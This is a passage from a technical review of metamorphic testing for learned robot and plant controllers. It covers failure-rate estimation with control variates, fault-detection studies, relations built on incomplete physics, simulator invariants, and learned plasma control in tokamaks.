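This bound requires sources drawn at random from the situations of interest, so it doesn't apply to tests generated by a search for violations. It also covers only violations of the relations tested. In the robot-arm experiments, 37% of the tests without a violation at a tolerance of 0.2 m still failed the task. The tester needs some labels to bound the failure rate itself.

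### Adding a few labels

A label here is a trusted verdict on whether the controller failed in a given run. Suppose a tester can afford 40 labels but can check a relation on 2,000 other runs. The labelled runs give these results:

| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 7 | 3 |
| Success | 3 | 27 |

Of the 40 labelled runs, 10 (25%) failed, and 25% had a violation. Only 20% of the 2,000 unlabelled runs had a violation. The labelled runs seem to have been slightly harder than average, so 25% is probably too high an estimate of the overall failure rate.

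A method called control variates turns this reasoning into a correction. If F is the failure rate in the labelled runs and G is the violation rate, the corrected estimate is

F − β (G in labelled runs − G in unlabelled runs).

The best β depends on how strongly violations and failures are correlated. With a very large unlabelled set, it is their covariance divided by the variance of the violations. Here β is 0.6, so the corrected failure rate is 25% − 0.6 × (25% − 20%) = 22%.

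The main benefit is a smaller margin of error. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, who use simulator results as the cheap signal for real vehicles and robots, show that with n labelled and k unlabelled runs the best β multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − (k / (k + n)) ρ²,

where ρ is now the correlation between the cheap signal and the real outcome. In the example, ρ is 0.6 and the standard error falls from 6.8 to 5.5 percentage points. The 40 labelled runs are worth about 62:

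| Correlation | With 20 unlabelled runs | With 200 | With unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 41 | 43 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 57 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 123 | 210 |

If violations are unrelated to failures, the tester gains nothing, however many relations they check. The unlabelled runs must also be separate source runs. Fifty follow-ups from one run may make its violation score more reliable, which can raise the correlation with failures, but they still count as one run. This favours single-action tests, because a log can supply thousands of source states.

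The labelled runs must be a random sample. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which combines simulated and real tests of robot arms, draws all its test situations from the same distribution and then randomly picks which ones to run on the real robot. Using the few available labels only on runs that look suspicious would bias the estimated failure rate. In the table above, labelling only the runs with a violation would give a rate of 70%.

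### The cost of estimating β

The tester also has to estimate β from the same 40 labels, and a poor estimate can do more harm than good. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate when the correction is worth making. They study prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that use the same kind of correction. For normally distributed data and a very large unlabelled set, it helps only if

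ρ > 1 / √(n − 2).

With 40 labels, the correlation between test results and labels has to exceed 0.16 for the tests to improve the estimate. If the correlation is zero, using the tests makes the estimate only about as precise as 39 labels would give alone. These figures are only a guide because they assume normally distributed data, and pass-or-fail verdicts aren't normally distributed.

Using the same labels to choose β and to calculate the failure rate also biases the estimate slightly and tends to make its confidence intervals too narrow, as Mani and colleagues show. It is safer to split the labels in half, estimate β on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the required correlation to 0.24.

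The original form of prediction-powered inference avoids the problem by fixing β at 1, but this can make the estimate less precise. If violations and failures are equally common and unrelated, it doubles the variance, so 40 labels give only as much precision as 20 would on their own.

A tester with several relations might want to combine them into one prediction of failure. Luo and colleagues similarly fit a model that predicts the real result from simulator measurements and features of the situation. Their condition for when this reduces the variance compares the correlations and dataset sizes, but doesn't account for the fact that labels used to fit the model can't also be used in the estimate. If a tester uses 20 of the 40 labels for fitting and has unlimited unlabelled runs, the combined prediction has to reach a correlation of about 0.82 to beat a single relation with a correlation of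 0.6. With so few labels, it is probably better to choose a simple score in advance, such as the share of relations violated.

### How much this saves on a real robot

The best hardware evidence uses simulations, rather than relation checks, to supplement a small number of real results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested learned controllers that pick up objects with a robot arm. The study had about 120 real objects with matching 3D models, and based each estimate on 60 pairs of real and simulated results plus hundreds or thousands of extra simulations.

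For one controller, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials needed for the same precision. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. Under the variance formula, the savings would be 52% and 35%. The actual savings were smaller probably because Badithela and colleagues fixed β at 1 and used confidence intervals guaranteed to be valid even for small samples. They warn that a control-variate method without this guarantee can give intervals that miss the true value too often.

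They then dropped one of the four starting positions from the second controller's tests, and the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05. Extra simulations no longer helped. The controller did worse from the dropped position than from the others, both in reality and in simulation. The simulator reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but it couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones.

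The same could happen with relation checks. If a drone's violations and failures both occur mostly in strong wind, they will correlate across all flights, but perhaps not among flights in calm air. A tester therefore can't assume that a correlation found in one set of situations holds in another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, recommends validating any such predictor against paired real-world outcomes.

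### Do violations go together with failures?

For learned controllers, the robot-arm counts give a rough estimate of the correlation between violating a relation and failing the task, which is 0.18 to 0.19 at all three tolerances. With that correlation, 40 labels combined with the test results would be about as informative as 41 labels alone, before accounting for the precision lost by estimating β. Most of those relations were based on language or appearance. Physics-based ones might do better, but a correlation of 0.6 would need to be measured before anyone relied on it.

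Another study, *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing* (Yang and Chui, 2021), compared whole models that predict the size of floods in Germany. One relation it tested was that more rainfall should produce more runoff. Yang and Chui were surprised to find no correlation between a model's accuracy and how consistently it satisfied such relations.

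This result shows that the more accurate models were not the more consistent ones. It doesn't show whether a given model's violations occur on the inputs where its predictions are wrong, which the control-variate method depends on. Accuracy and consistency may also have been uncorrelated because they were measured on different inputs. *Consistent with knowledge or consistent with observation?* (2021), a conference abstract on the flood models, reports that many models failed to predict higher floods from more rain when the inputs differed from the observed data, a failure that an accuracy score on observed floods can't detect.

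More recent work on rivers in the United States supports this explanation. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared neural networks with traditional models built from simplified physical principles. They raised rainfall by 10% or temperature by 1 °C and checked whether the predicted river flow changed as experts expected. The networks fitted past data better, but their responses sometimes went against expectations. Sometimes even the direction of the response depended on which data the network had trained on. The researchers had chosen rivers where all their main models fitted past data well, so a poor fit can't explain the differences.

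Reichert and colleagues also found cases where every model passed but the models predicted flow changes of different sizes. Like any monotone relation, this one tested only the direction of the change, so it couldn't show which model was right.

Experiments that make a controller more consistent and then measure its performance suggest that consistency helps some controllers, but a tester can't infer performance from it. In simulation, Zhen and colleagues' symmetry penalties raised the average reward of a two-legged walker by 35% and of a four-legged one by 33%, compared with the same training method without them. Of the four penalty weights tested, 0.1 worked best, while 0.25 and 0.5 made training unstable and gave the worst results. In the study by Cathomen and colleagues, mirrored data made the robot's movements more symmetric but didn't speed up training or improve its scores, some of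 which fell.

### How many faults do relations catch?

The most encouraging results on fault detection are from 2014 and concern ordinary software. Liu and colleagues asked students to write relations for five Java programs after three hours of training. The researchers then planted between 212 and 1,905 faults in each program, one at a time. To score a set of relations, they compared it with two alternatives, one that notices only crashes and one that knows every right answer:

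score = (faults caught by relations − faults caught by crashes) / (faults caught by right answers − faults caught by crashes)

A score of 0 means the relations add nothing to watching for crashes, and 1 means they work as well as checking against the right answers. On average, three to six relations were enough for a score of at least 0.9, depending on the program. The relations also exposed three real faults in two of the original programs.

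The variety of relations mattered as well as their number. Four experienced testers sorted the relations into groups of similar ones. Relations taken from different groups caught significantly more faults than relations chosen at random in 14 of the 20 combinations of tester and program, and the results also varied less. For a drone, this suggests combining a mirror test with a time shift and a monotone relation instead of using three kinds of rotation.

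Five years later, Saha and Kanewala (2019) got a much worse result in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*. Eleven relations caught only 105 of 709 faults (14.8%) planted in the nearest-neighbour classifier in Weka, a widely used machine-learning package. This classifier labels a new example by looking at the most similar examples in its training data. In 2011, Xie and colleagues had reported that the same relations caught 19 of 24 planted faults (79%). Saha and Kanewala think the earlier study's small selection of faults was not representative.

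If a tester initially puts the probability of a fault at 50%, a pass lowers it to 17% when the relations catch 79% of faults, but only to 46% when they catch 14.8%.

The 14.8% also conflicts with a separate comparison in the paper. One program generated 609 of the faults and another generated the other 100. In the comparison, the relations caught 35.1% of the 100 and 43.6% of a random 100 from the 609. If they caught about 35 of the 100, then only about 70 of the 105 faults caught in total came from the 609. A random 100 of the 609 should therefore include about 12 caught faults, not 44. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

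The 14.8% and the 2014 study's scores measure different things, so they don't show that relations have become less effective since then. In the 2014 study, the full set of relations scored 0.96 on a program that also searches for nearest neighbours. That score is relative to what a tester with all the right answers would catch using about as many tests, while the 14.8% is a share of all the planted faults. Some of the missed faults may not have changed any output in the tests, and a tester with the right answers would have missed those too. The programs' outputs also differ. A classifier returns only a label, which often stays the same when something inside goes wrong. Faults may be easier to detect in a controller that outputs a continuous command, provided the tolerance is tight enough.

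*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes criteria for judging a set of tests before relying on it. The criteria cover both the relations and the source inputs, because a good relation is of little use on inputs that never trigger the fault.

Both fault-detection studies planted faults in program code. A learned controller's faults are often in its weights, and changing one line of code imitates those faults poorly. Testers can get a more relevant detection rate by damaging copies of their own controller in realistic ways, for example by training a copy without crosswind flights, delaying its observations by 0.1 seconds or swapping two sensor inputs. Someone who didn't write the relations should choose the damage, since it is easy to pick faults that the relations happen to catch.

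## When the physical principles are incomplete or unknown

A test can catch most planted faults and still rest on the wrong physics. It may then fail a good controller or pass a bad one, and running it more often won't help. Four errors have different effects and need different remedies:

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The relation is false for the real plant | The tester leaves out friction | Correct controllers fail |
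| The relation holds in only part of the operating range | The tester leaves out air resistance, which hardly matters at low speed | Correct controllers fail outside that part |
| The relation is missing because nobody knew the effect | The tester doesn't know that a drone hovering just above the ground needs less thrust | Faulty controllers pass |
| The test and the simulator share a mistake | Both leave out friction | Controllers pass every test and then fail on the real plant |

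In a fusion device, where physicists understand the plasma only in part, all four can occur together.

### A pendulum with friction

The scaling relation between short and long pendulums assumed that there was no friction. A real bearing resists the motion with a torque of roughly bθ̇, where b measures the friction:

ml²θ̈ = mgl sin θ − bθ̇ + τ

Dividing by mgl and measuring time in units of √(l/g), as before, gives

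θ″ = sin θ − [b/(ml√(gl))] θ′ + τ/(mgl).

Friction adds a second ratio, b/(ml√(gl)), which also has to match. If the mass and bearing stay the same, lengthening the pendulum from 1 m to 4 m makes l√l 8 times as large and reduces this ratio to one eighth. Friction then affects the long pendulum much less than the short one, so the long pendulum's motion is no longer a scaled copy of the short one's.

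Suppose b = 1 N·m·s, and the controller has to bring the pendulum back to upright along a planned path, which the tester scales along with the pendulum. At each moment, only one torque keeps the pendulum on that path. The pendulum is moving away from upright, so friction helps to slow it down and the controller should push a little less:

| Quantity | 1 m pendulum | 4 m pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Angular velocity | 0.5 rad/s | 0.25 rad/s |
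| Torque needed without friction | −4 N·m | −16 N·m |
| Help from friction | 0.5 N·m | 0.25 N·m |
| Correct command | −3.5 N·m | −15.75 N·m |

A tester who left out friction expects the second command to be 4 times the first. Dividing the second command, −15.75 N·m, by 4 gives −3.94 N·m, which differs from the first command, −3.5 N·m, by 0.44 N·m. If the tolerance is 0.2 N·m, the test fails a controller whose commands are both correct. A controller that ignores friction commands −4 and −16 N·m and satisfies the relation exactly, although both commands are wrong.

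Once the tester knows about the friction, the relation is easy to repair. In a simulator, they can raise b to 8 N·m·s for the long pendulum, which makes the correct command −14 N·m, exactly 4 times −3.5. On real hardware, they can keep the bearing and reduce the long pendulum's mass to 0.125 kg. The friction ratio then matches, and all torques should be half as large as on the short pendulum, which makes the correct command −1.75 N·m. The tester could also keep the original relation but use it only for slow motion. The mismatch is ⅞bθ̇, so it stays below 0.2 N·m when the short pendulum turns more slowly than about 0.23 rad/s.

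It is hard to notice when something is missing from the assumed physics. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) points out that dimensional analysis assumes a complete list of the relevant quantities. The paper compares this to needing to know every possible confounding variable in causal inference, and suggests checking the list by intervening on the system.

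For the pendulum, one such experiment is enough. The tester lets it hang down, switches off the motor, gives it a small push and watches it swing. The swings would stay the same size without friction, but with the numbers above, the short pendulum's swings shrink by half about every 1.4 seconds. The controller isn't used in this experiment, so its faults can't affect the result.

### A relation that works only at low speed

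Villar and colleagues use a falling object as an example. If only its mass, its height h and gravity g matter, the units alone show that the time to fall is a constant times √(h/g). Falling from 4 times the height should therefore take twice as long.

Suppose a hovering drone has to drop a package onto a cart that passes below. Its controller must release the package one fall time before the cart arrives, so a height 4 times as large should double this lead time. Air resistance breaks the relation, but only gradually. If the package can't fall faster than 20 m/s, the correct lead times are:

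| Heights compared | Correct lead times | Excess over doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m and 4 m | 0.45 s and 0.91 s | 1% |
| 10 m and 40 m | 1.47 s and 3.31 s | 12% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the relation holds for low drops, but a correct controller violates it for high ones. A tester who first tried it at 1 m and 4 m might conclude that it is valid and then trust the false alarms from higher drops. Testers should therefore check a relation against the real plant at the edges of the range where they plan to use it, and write that range into the preconditions.

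### Effects that nobody knew about

Missing knowledge can lead to a false relation or to no relation. A tester who doesn't know that drones need less thrust near the ground may assert that hovering thrust doesn't depend on height, and good controllers will fail the test. Or they may write no relation about height, and a controller that handles the last half metre of descent badly will pass.

Li and colleagues' NOETHER procedure could not derive certain rules about control rods and boron, but this is a milder case because reactor engineers already knew them.

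A relation derived from incomplete physics can be convincing but wrong. In the late 19th century, physicists wanted to predict how much light a hot object gives off at each wavelength. From the temperature T, the wavelength λ, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k, the only formula they could build with the right units was a multiple of ckT/λ⁴. It implies that doubling the temperature doubles the brightness at every wavelength. The correct formula, which Max Planck found in 1900, includes a quantity missing from that list, now called Planck's constant. According to his formula, heating an object from 3,000 to 6,000 kelvin roughly doubles its brightness at a wavelength of 48 micrometres, but makes it about 13 times as bright at 0.96 micrometres.

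Villar and colleagues recreated this episode in a small experiment with computer-generated measurements. A model that had to respect units couldn't fit the data when given only the four old quantities. When they let it add one constant with unknown units and size, it fitted well and outperformed an ordinary neural network. The constant it found had the same units as ck/h², where h is Planck's constant, and was within a factor of two of the value of ck/h².

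In a second experiment, they trained a model of a double pendulum with springs. The model had to give equivalent predictions in every coordinate system, but it didn't receive the direction of gravity. It learned that direction from the motion to within 0.00016 radians.

These models are predictors for toy problems, and they needed measured outcomes to learn from. The same idea could still help test a controller. If no formula with consistent units fits the plant's recorded motion, the list of quantities is probably incomplete, and metamorphic relations based on it are unsafe to use. This check uses measurements of the plant, which are often easier to get than correct actions.

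### When the simulator is wrong in the same way

Suppose the engineers who build a simulator and the testers who write the relations both start from the frictionless equation. A network then learns in that simulator to swing the pendulum up with just enough energy to reach the top. It succeeds in every simulated run, and it can satisfy both the scaling and mirror relations. On the real pendulum, friction uses up some of the energy, so the pendulum falls back before it reaches the top.

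More simulated tests can't reveal the error, because every comparison uses the same wrong equation. A second simulator helps only if it doesn't share the assumption, and two teams who learned from the same textbook may well share it. Running the real plant is the most reliable way to find the error. Even the short test with the motor off would be enough, since the real swings shrink while the simulated ones stay the same size.

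### River models that contradicted the experts

The river study by Reichert and colleagues is the most detailed example of learned responses conflicting with expert expectations. Its models only predict river flow, but the same questions arise when a controller violates a relation that experts aren't sure about.

The study compared three models that predict river flow from rain, snowfall and temperature. Two were conceptual models, GR4neige and HBV, which use simplified equations for water stored as snow, in the soil and underground. The researchers fitted these separately to each river. The third was an LSTM, a type of neural network for data that change over time, which they trained on 671 river basins across the United States at once. They used 15 years of data to fit all three models and another 15 to check them.

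For the metamorphic tests, they chose four basins of each of three types. If Q(P, T) is the flow that a model predicts from precipitation P and temperature T, they calculated

Q(1.1P, T) − Q(P, T) and Q(P, T + 1 °C) − Q(P, T)

for every day and compared these differences with what they expected:

| Type of basin | 10% more precipitation | 1 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Low and warm | More flow, mostly when it rains | Less flow, especially in summer, because more water evaporates |
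| High and snowy | More flow, mostly when the snow melts | More flow at first, because snow melts earlier, then less because it runs out earlier |
| Intermediate | A mixture of the two | A mixture of the two |

Even the simple expectations have exceptions. A larger flood travels faster, so extra rain can make the peak arrive earlier. The flow just after the original peak may then be lower than it was without the extra rain, although more water passes overall. A test that required more flow every day would therefore sometimes fail a correct model. The expectations also assume that the changes are too small to alter the vegetation or soil.

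The three models scored 0.82 to 0.92 in these basins on the years used for fitting and 0.67 to 0.91 on the other years. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

In the low basins, all three models responded to extra rain in about the same way, as expected. But when the temperature rose, the conceptual models predicted less flow and the network often predicted more, especially during floods. This is hard to explain physically, since the test adds no water and warmer air increases evaporation.

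Reichert and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that the experts were wrong, and the conceptual models could share their mistake because they come from the same expert knowledge. The network, trained on data from many climates, might have learned how a basin's vegetation and soil change with warming. The second explanation is that the network was wrong about conditions unlike its training data.

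To find out, they changed the training data and the network's inputs:

| Training data | Response to warming in the low basins |
|---|---|
| All 671 basins | Contradicted the experts |
| All 671 basins, with less information about each | Contradicted the experts |
| 515 basins below 1,000 m on average | Contradicted the experts |
| 361 basins below 500 m | Contradicted the experts, but less |
| 211 basins below 300 m | Mostly agreed with the experts |

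Each of the last three versions was trained five times from different random starting points, so one unlucky training run can't explain the pattern. The response to extra rain hardly changed between versions.

Where two versions predict opposite changes, at least one must be wrong, even without experts to say which, because the same warming can't both increase and decrease a river's flow on the same day. The versions' accuracy on past data didn't reveal this.

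Deciding which version is wrong requires more judgement. Reichert and colleagues conclude that the experts were probably right and the training was at fault, because the network agreed with the experts when it was trained only on low basins. This explanation seems better because warm weather increases the flow in snowy basins for part of the year, and the network may have carried this pattern over to basins with almost no snow. The response that contradicted the experts also weakened steadily as the researchers removed higher basins from the training data.

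However, they chose these training sets after seeing the conflict, and agreement with the experts doesn't prove that the experts are right. Historical data don't settle it either, because most regions that got warmer also got more rain, so the data don't isolate the effect of temperature.

The high and intermediate basins are harder to judge. All the models mostly responded in the expected direction, but the network's responses were generally smaller and smoother, and the expectations don't cover the size of a response. The two conceptual models often agreed with each other, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they are built on many of the same ideas. In the intermediate basins, the models sometimes disagreed about the direction of the temperature effect. Reichert and colleagues still count these cases as qualitative passes, because the mixture of snow and warm-weather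 effects makes the right direction unclear.

The hardest case, which didn't occur in this study, would be if all the models agreed with each other but contradicted the experts. The models might share a flaw or the experts might have overlooked something, and the tester couldn't find out which by training more versions.

The study covers only 12 hand-picked basins, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But its main technique would work for controllers. A developer can train several copies of a controller on different parts of the data and check whether they respond to a change in opposite directions. Unlike a river prediction problem, a control problem can have two right answers, such as flying left or right around a pillar, so opposite responses may both be correct.

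### Finding relations in data

When no principle is available, a program can search recorded behaviour for relations. *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) describes a genetic search tool for ordinary Java programs. The tool starts with simple changes to the input, such as swapping two numbers or adding 1, and then evolves rules for how the output should change. A good rule holds for the original program but is violated by many deliberately damaged copies.

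The tool found a correct and useful relation for a program that calculates powers. Lowering the exponent by 1 divides the result by the base, as in 2⁷ = 2⁸/2. A search that uses too few examples could also conclude that lowering the exponent always changes the result, which is false when the base is 1.

To remove such accidental rules, Ayerdi and colleagues tested every rule on new inputs. Between 3% and 90% of the rules survived, depending on the program. In 18 of 23 programs, the surviving rules caught more than 20% of planted faults on average.

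Accidental rules are a particular danger when there are few recordings. Suppose a search tries 10,000 rules that each hold in 90% of flights. Each rule has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of holding in all of 50 recorded flights, so about 50 false rules would hold in every recording. Testing those rules on 50 new flights would eliminate nearly all of them.

Cho, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Metamorphic Relations*, searched the logs of a physical robot vehicle that used a colour sensor to follow a lane and a distance sensor to keep behind another vehicle. Engineers wrote four initial rules, and a genetic search modified them to fit 50 logs of about 10 seconds each. The rules describe how readings follow one another within a single run, so they are looser than relations between two separate tests.

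The scores below show how often each rule's prediction came true when its condition held:

| Engineers' rule | Score | Modified rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the colour reading is above its target, it is below the target 0.05 s later | 18% | If the reading is below its target, it is still below 0.05 s later | 75% |
| If the gap is too large, it is smaller 0.05 s later | 50% | If the gap is too large, it is smaller 1.45 s later | 75% |
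| If the colour reading is above its target, the steering angle is smaller 0.05 s later | 67% | The same, but 0.6 s later | 82% |
| If the gap grows, the speed rises | 98.0% | If the gap grows, the speed rises or stays the same | 98.2% |

The search made useful improvements to the second and third rules by accounting for the time the vehicle needs to respond. The second rule's delay is close to the search's 1.5-second limit, so a longer delay might have fitted better.

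The first rule scored higher because the modification weakened it so much that it is almost useless. In the original rule, the engineers expected the vehicle to correct its position unrealistically fast. The modified rule requires only that a reading tend to stay on the same side of its target for a twentieth of a second, so a vehicle that drifted to that side of the lane and never came back would satisfy it.

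Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the rule is wrong or that the vehicle is faulty. The search can't distinguish the two because it rewards any rule that matches the logs. They had engineers review the results but did not test whether the new rules find faults.

### When a rule contains the fault

For example, a program that searches the mirrored drone's logs for a relation may find that the tilt on one side (2.5°) is always 0.625 times the tilt on the other (4°). The faulty controller will always pass a test based on this relation, but a controller repaired to tilt 4° on both sides will fail it.

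This circularity affects any rule that a program learns from the behaviour of the system under test. Ayerdi and colleagues say that their tool captures what a program does, which may differ from what it should do, so a person may have to check the rules. Such rules are still useful for regression testing, which checks whether a new version behaves differently from the old one, but they don't show that the old version was right.

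New recordings eliminate rules that hold by chance, but not rules caused by a fault in the controller, because the controller will repeat the fault in every new flight. Eliminating those requires recordings from a source that doesn't share the fault, such as a human pilot or a controller that a different team designed. Even then, if both sets of recordings come from the same aircraft, something like a bent propeller can produce the same false rule in both.

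Experimenting on the plant directly gives stronger evidence. The tester can replace the controller with fixed commands and tilt the drone 4° each way to find out whether the factor of 0.625 comes from the plant or the controller. If the drone accelerates equally in both directions, and the task is symmetric too, there is no reason for the controller to treat the two sides differently. If a steady breeze or an uneven frame makes the accelerations differ, the factor may be partly justified. This test takes a few short flights and doesn't require knowing the best tilt.

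Experts can also reject a rule because they see no reason for it. They would probably question a factor of 0.625 on a symmetric drone. But experts can be wrong, as the first rule for the robot vehicle shows. It helps if they write down what they expect before seeing the controller's responses, since it is easy to invent an explanation for a pattern afterwards.

Another approach is to test whether following a rule improves the result. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from learned controllers for Pac-Man and simulated driving. One rule was that the controller avoids going north when there is a wall and no food in that direction. The researchers used hand-written symmetries to extend each rule to similar situations, in this case the other three directions. They then forced the controller to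 follow the extended rules and checked whether it earned more reward.

If it did, the controller had learned something sensible in one situation and failed to apply it in others. A rule that only describes a bad habit is unlikely to pass this check, because the reward comes from the task.

Depending on the game, between 5% and 16% of the rule sets gave a significant improvement. The paper's text gives a range of 5% to 24%, but its tables show that the 24% came from random rules, which the researchers used for comparison. The lowest rate may be mostly chance, because the statistical test can give false positives in a few percent of cases. Random rules did better than extracted ones in three of the five driving tasks and worse in the other eight environments. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not have suited those three tasks well.

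Following a selection of the best rules raised the average reward in every environment, usually by much more than doubling the training time did. In one driving task, the average reward rose from 48 to 194, while longer training raised it to 74.

This method avoids much of the circularity, but it needs a trustworthy reward and many runs. Tappler and colleagues used 100 or 250 simulated runs for each set of rules. If the simulator leaves out friction, the reward will favour rules that work without friction.

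### Using invariants to find faults in simulators

Since so many tests depend on simulators, it is useful to check the simulator separately. An invariant is a quantity that physics keeps constant. For example, a pendulum that swings freely without friction keeps

½θ̇² + (g/l) cos θ

constant, because this is its energy divided by ml². A program can find the factor g/l from recorded motion by looking for the combination of θ̇² and cos θ that changes least. With g = 10 m/s² and a 1 m pendulum, the result should be 10 per second squared. If someone has entered a length of 1.3 m in the simulator, the program will find about 7.7.

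The tester finds the fault by comparing 7.7 with the expected 10. Accepting 7.7 as a newly discovered law would be the circular mistake. If gravity is correct, the length must be wrong, because only a length of 1.3 m gives 7.7. The comparison can't reveal a wrong mass, because the mass cancels out.

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) applies this idea to more complicated simulators. Its main examples are Acrobot, a pendulum with two links, and Reacher, a simple robot arm. The equations include energy conservation and geometric rules such as cos²θ + sin²θ = 1.

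The method first checks the suspect simulator against a list of equations that a correct simulator should satisfy. When the simulator breaks an equation, the method recovers the version the simulator follows instead and tries to explain the difference by changing one physical constant at a time. If no single constant explains the difference, the method reports that.

The researchers planted 15 faults, including wrong masses, a missing force and swapped sensor readings. Without measurement noise, the first step detected all 15 and identified the equations they broke, with no false alarms on two correct simulators. The second step identified the wrong constant in all seven cases that involved one. With slight noise, the first step detected 12 faults when the researchers compared whole runs, and the second identified only two constants. The second step is therefore suitable for simulators but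 not for most logs from real hardware.

A direct comparison of matching runs from a correct and a faulty simulator also found all 15 faults, even with noise, but didn't identify which physical law each one broke. An ordinary statistical test given the same equations identified the broken ones almost as well, in 14 of 15 cases. The benefit comes mainly from having a trusted list of equations. No such list exists when the physics is unknown, and a list that leaves out friction can't show that the simulator should have included it.

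They then compared 350 pairs of published simulator versions and found no changes in the physics. But the comparison did reveal three practical problems:

- In Reacher, the simulator calculates the fingertip's position at a slightly different moment from the joint angles. The error is a few billionths, too small to affect a controller's score.
- Acrobot's default time step of 0.2 seconds is so coarse that the simulated energy drifts. This drift hid even a 30% error in a mass or length. With a step of 0.05 seconds, the method could locate errors of 0.1%.
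- In a chaotic double pendulum, rounding differences between versions grew tenfold about every 32 steps. After a long run, they looked like a large change in the physics, so the researchers compared only the first step.

Training may not expose such faults. In one experiment, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave a learning controller extra rewards based on an energy formula from a faulty model of Acrobot. With a mass error of 100%, the controller learned about as fast as with the correct formula. Learning became noticeably slower only at 300%.

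They also trained 84 networks to predict Acrobot's motion, not to control it. Penalizing predictions that broke the equations didn't make long predictions more accurate. Among networks trained without the penalty, one-step error had a rank correlation of 0.93 with long-run accuracy, compared with 0.77 for how badly the predictions broke the equations. A tester with measured outcomes should therefore use one-step error. But checking predictions against the equations needs no measured outcomes, so it could still be valuable when ground truth is scarce.

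### What can be tested without knowing the physics

Some relations remain available even when nobody understands the plant. Villar and colleagues distinguish passive symmetries, which come from how people describe a situation, from active ones, which describe how the world behaves. Passive symmetries are true by definition. Active ones need evidence, and an experiment can prove them wrong:

| Quantity | Changing only the description | Changing the situation |
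|---|---|---|
| Size | Give distances in feet instead of metres | Build a drone twice as large |
| Direction | Turn the map's axes | Turn the drone and its target |
| Labels | Renumber the drones in a swarm | Swap the positions of two drones |
| Time | Count seconds from a different starting moment | Fly an hour later |

The changes in the middle column shouldn't affect what any drone physically does. If converting the data from metres to feet changes the flight, something is wrong with the software, whatever the laws of aerodynamics are. The changes in the right-hand column might matter for reasons the tester doesn't know. For example, one of the two drones may have a weaker motor, or the air may be warmer and the battery colder an hour later.

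The tester still has to convert everything consistently. A network that trained on metres and receives only the number 3.28 will treat it as 3.28 m, even if the tester meant feet. The units test therefore applies to a whole system in which the input units are specified, including the code that converts them. It is good at finding a forgotten conversion but reveals little about what the network has learned.

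A relation based on turning the axes can fail if the controller's inputs omit a relevant quantity, even though the relation seems to need no physics. Suppose a controller was trained where the wind always blew from the north, and it learned to lean north without receiving a wind measurement. If the tester turns the axes, the controller will lean in the wrong direction. Villar and colleagues warn that a passive symmetry is exact only if the data include every relevant quantity, which is difficult to guarantee in practice.

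Shifting time is safest when the tester adds the same amount to every timestamp. This can expose a controller that has learned to rely on the date or whose clock counter overflows. If the controller needs the time of day, perhaps to allow for sunlight, the tester must also give it the new start time. The tester can repeat a run with fixed commands to check separately whether the plant itself behaves the same an hour later.

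None of these tests can show how a controller should respond to a heavier load, a stronger wind or a failing motor. Without some knowledge of the plant, the tester can't predict even the direction of the right response. A controller that always commands a tilt of 0° passes every test in the middle column.

For such changes, a tester first has to learn something about the plant. A few runs with fixed commands and different loads may be enough to establish the direction of an effect, for example that a heavier drone needs more thrust to hover. Until then, the tester should defer the relation or use it only as a stress test.

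## A worked case: controlling plasma in a fusion device

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Tokamaks are a useful test case because they already use learned control, experiments on them are expensive, and physicists understand the plasma's magnetic shape much better than its turbulence.

### The control task

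The magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls, where it would lose heat and damage the machine. A controller reads magnetic and other sensors and adjusts the coils thousands of times a second. If the controller fails, the plasma can hit the wall or end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the whole plasma that can damage a large machine. Each experiment is called a shot and lasts only a second or two on some of the machines discussed here.

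In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL replaced several feedback controllers on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, with a single neural network. According to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*, the network learned in a simulator and then adjusted 19 coils on the real machine about 10,000 times a second, keeping the plasma's current and shape within a few percent of their targets. One outside expert cautioned that wider use would require a simulator with more detailed turbulence physics.

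### Five relevant shots

To end each shot safely, operators lower the current and heating in a phase called the rampdown, which often pushes the plasma towards several stability limits at once. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 311 earlier shots to predict this phase. Only five of those shots were in the high-performance regime relevant to a reactor, and none of the five had a complete rampdown.

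The model combines simple equations for energy and particles with neural networks that fill in the missing physics. One network, for example, corrects the predicted rate of heat loss, but can change the predicted confinement time by at most 25%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with the model to plan rampdowns, which they programmed into TCV's ordinary control system. The learned part therefore set the plan in advance and did not react during the shot.

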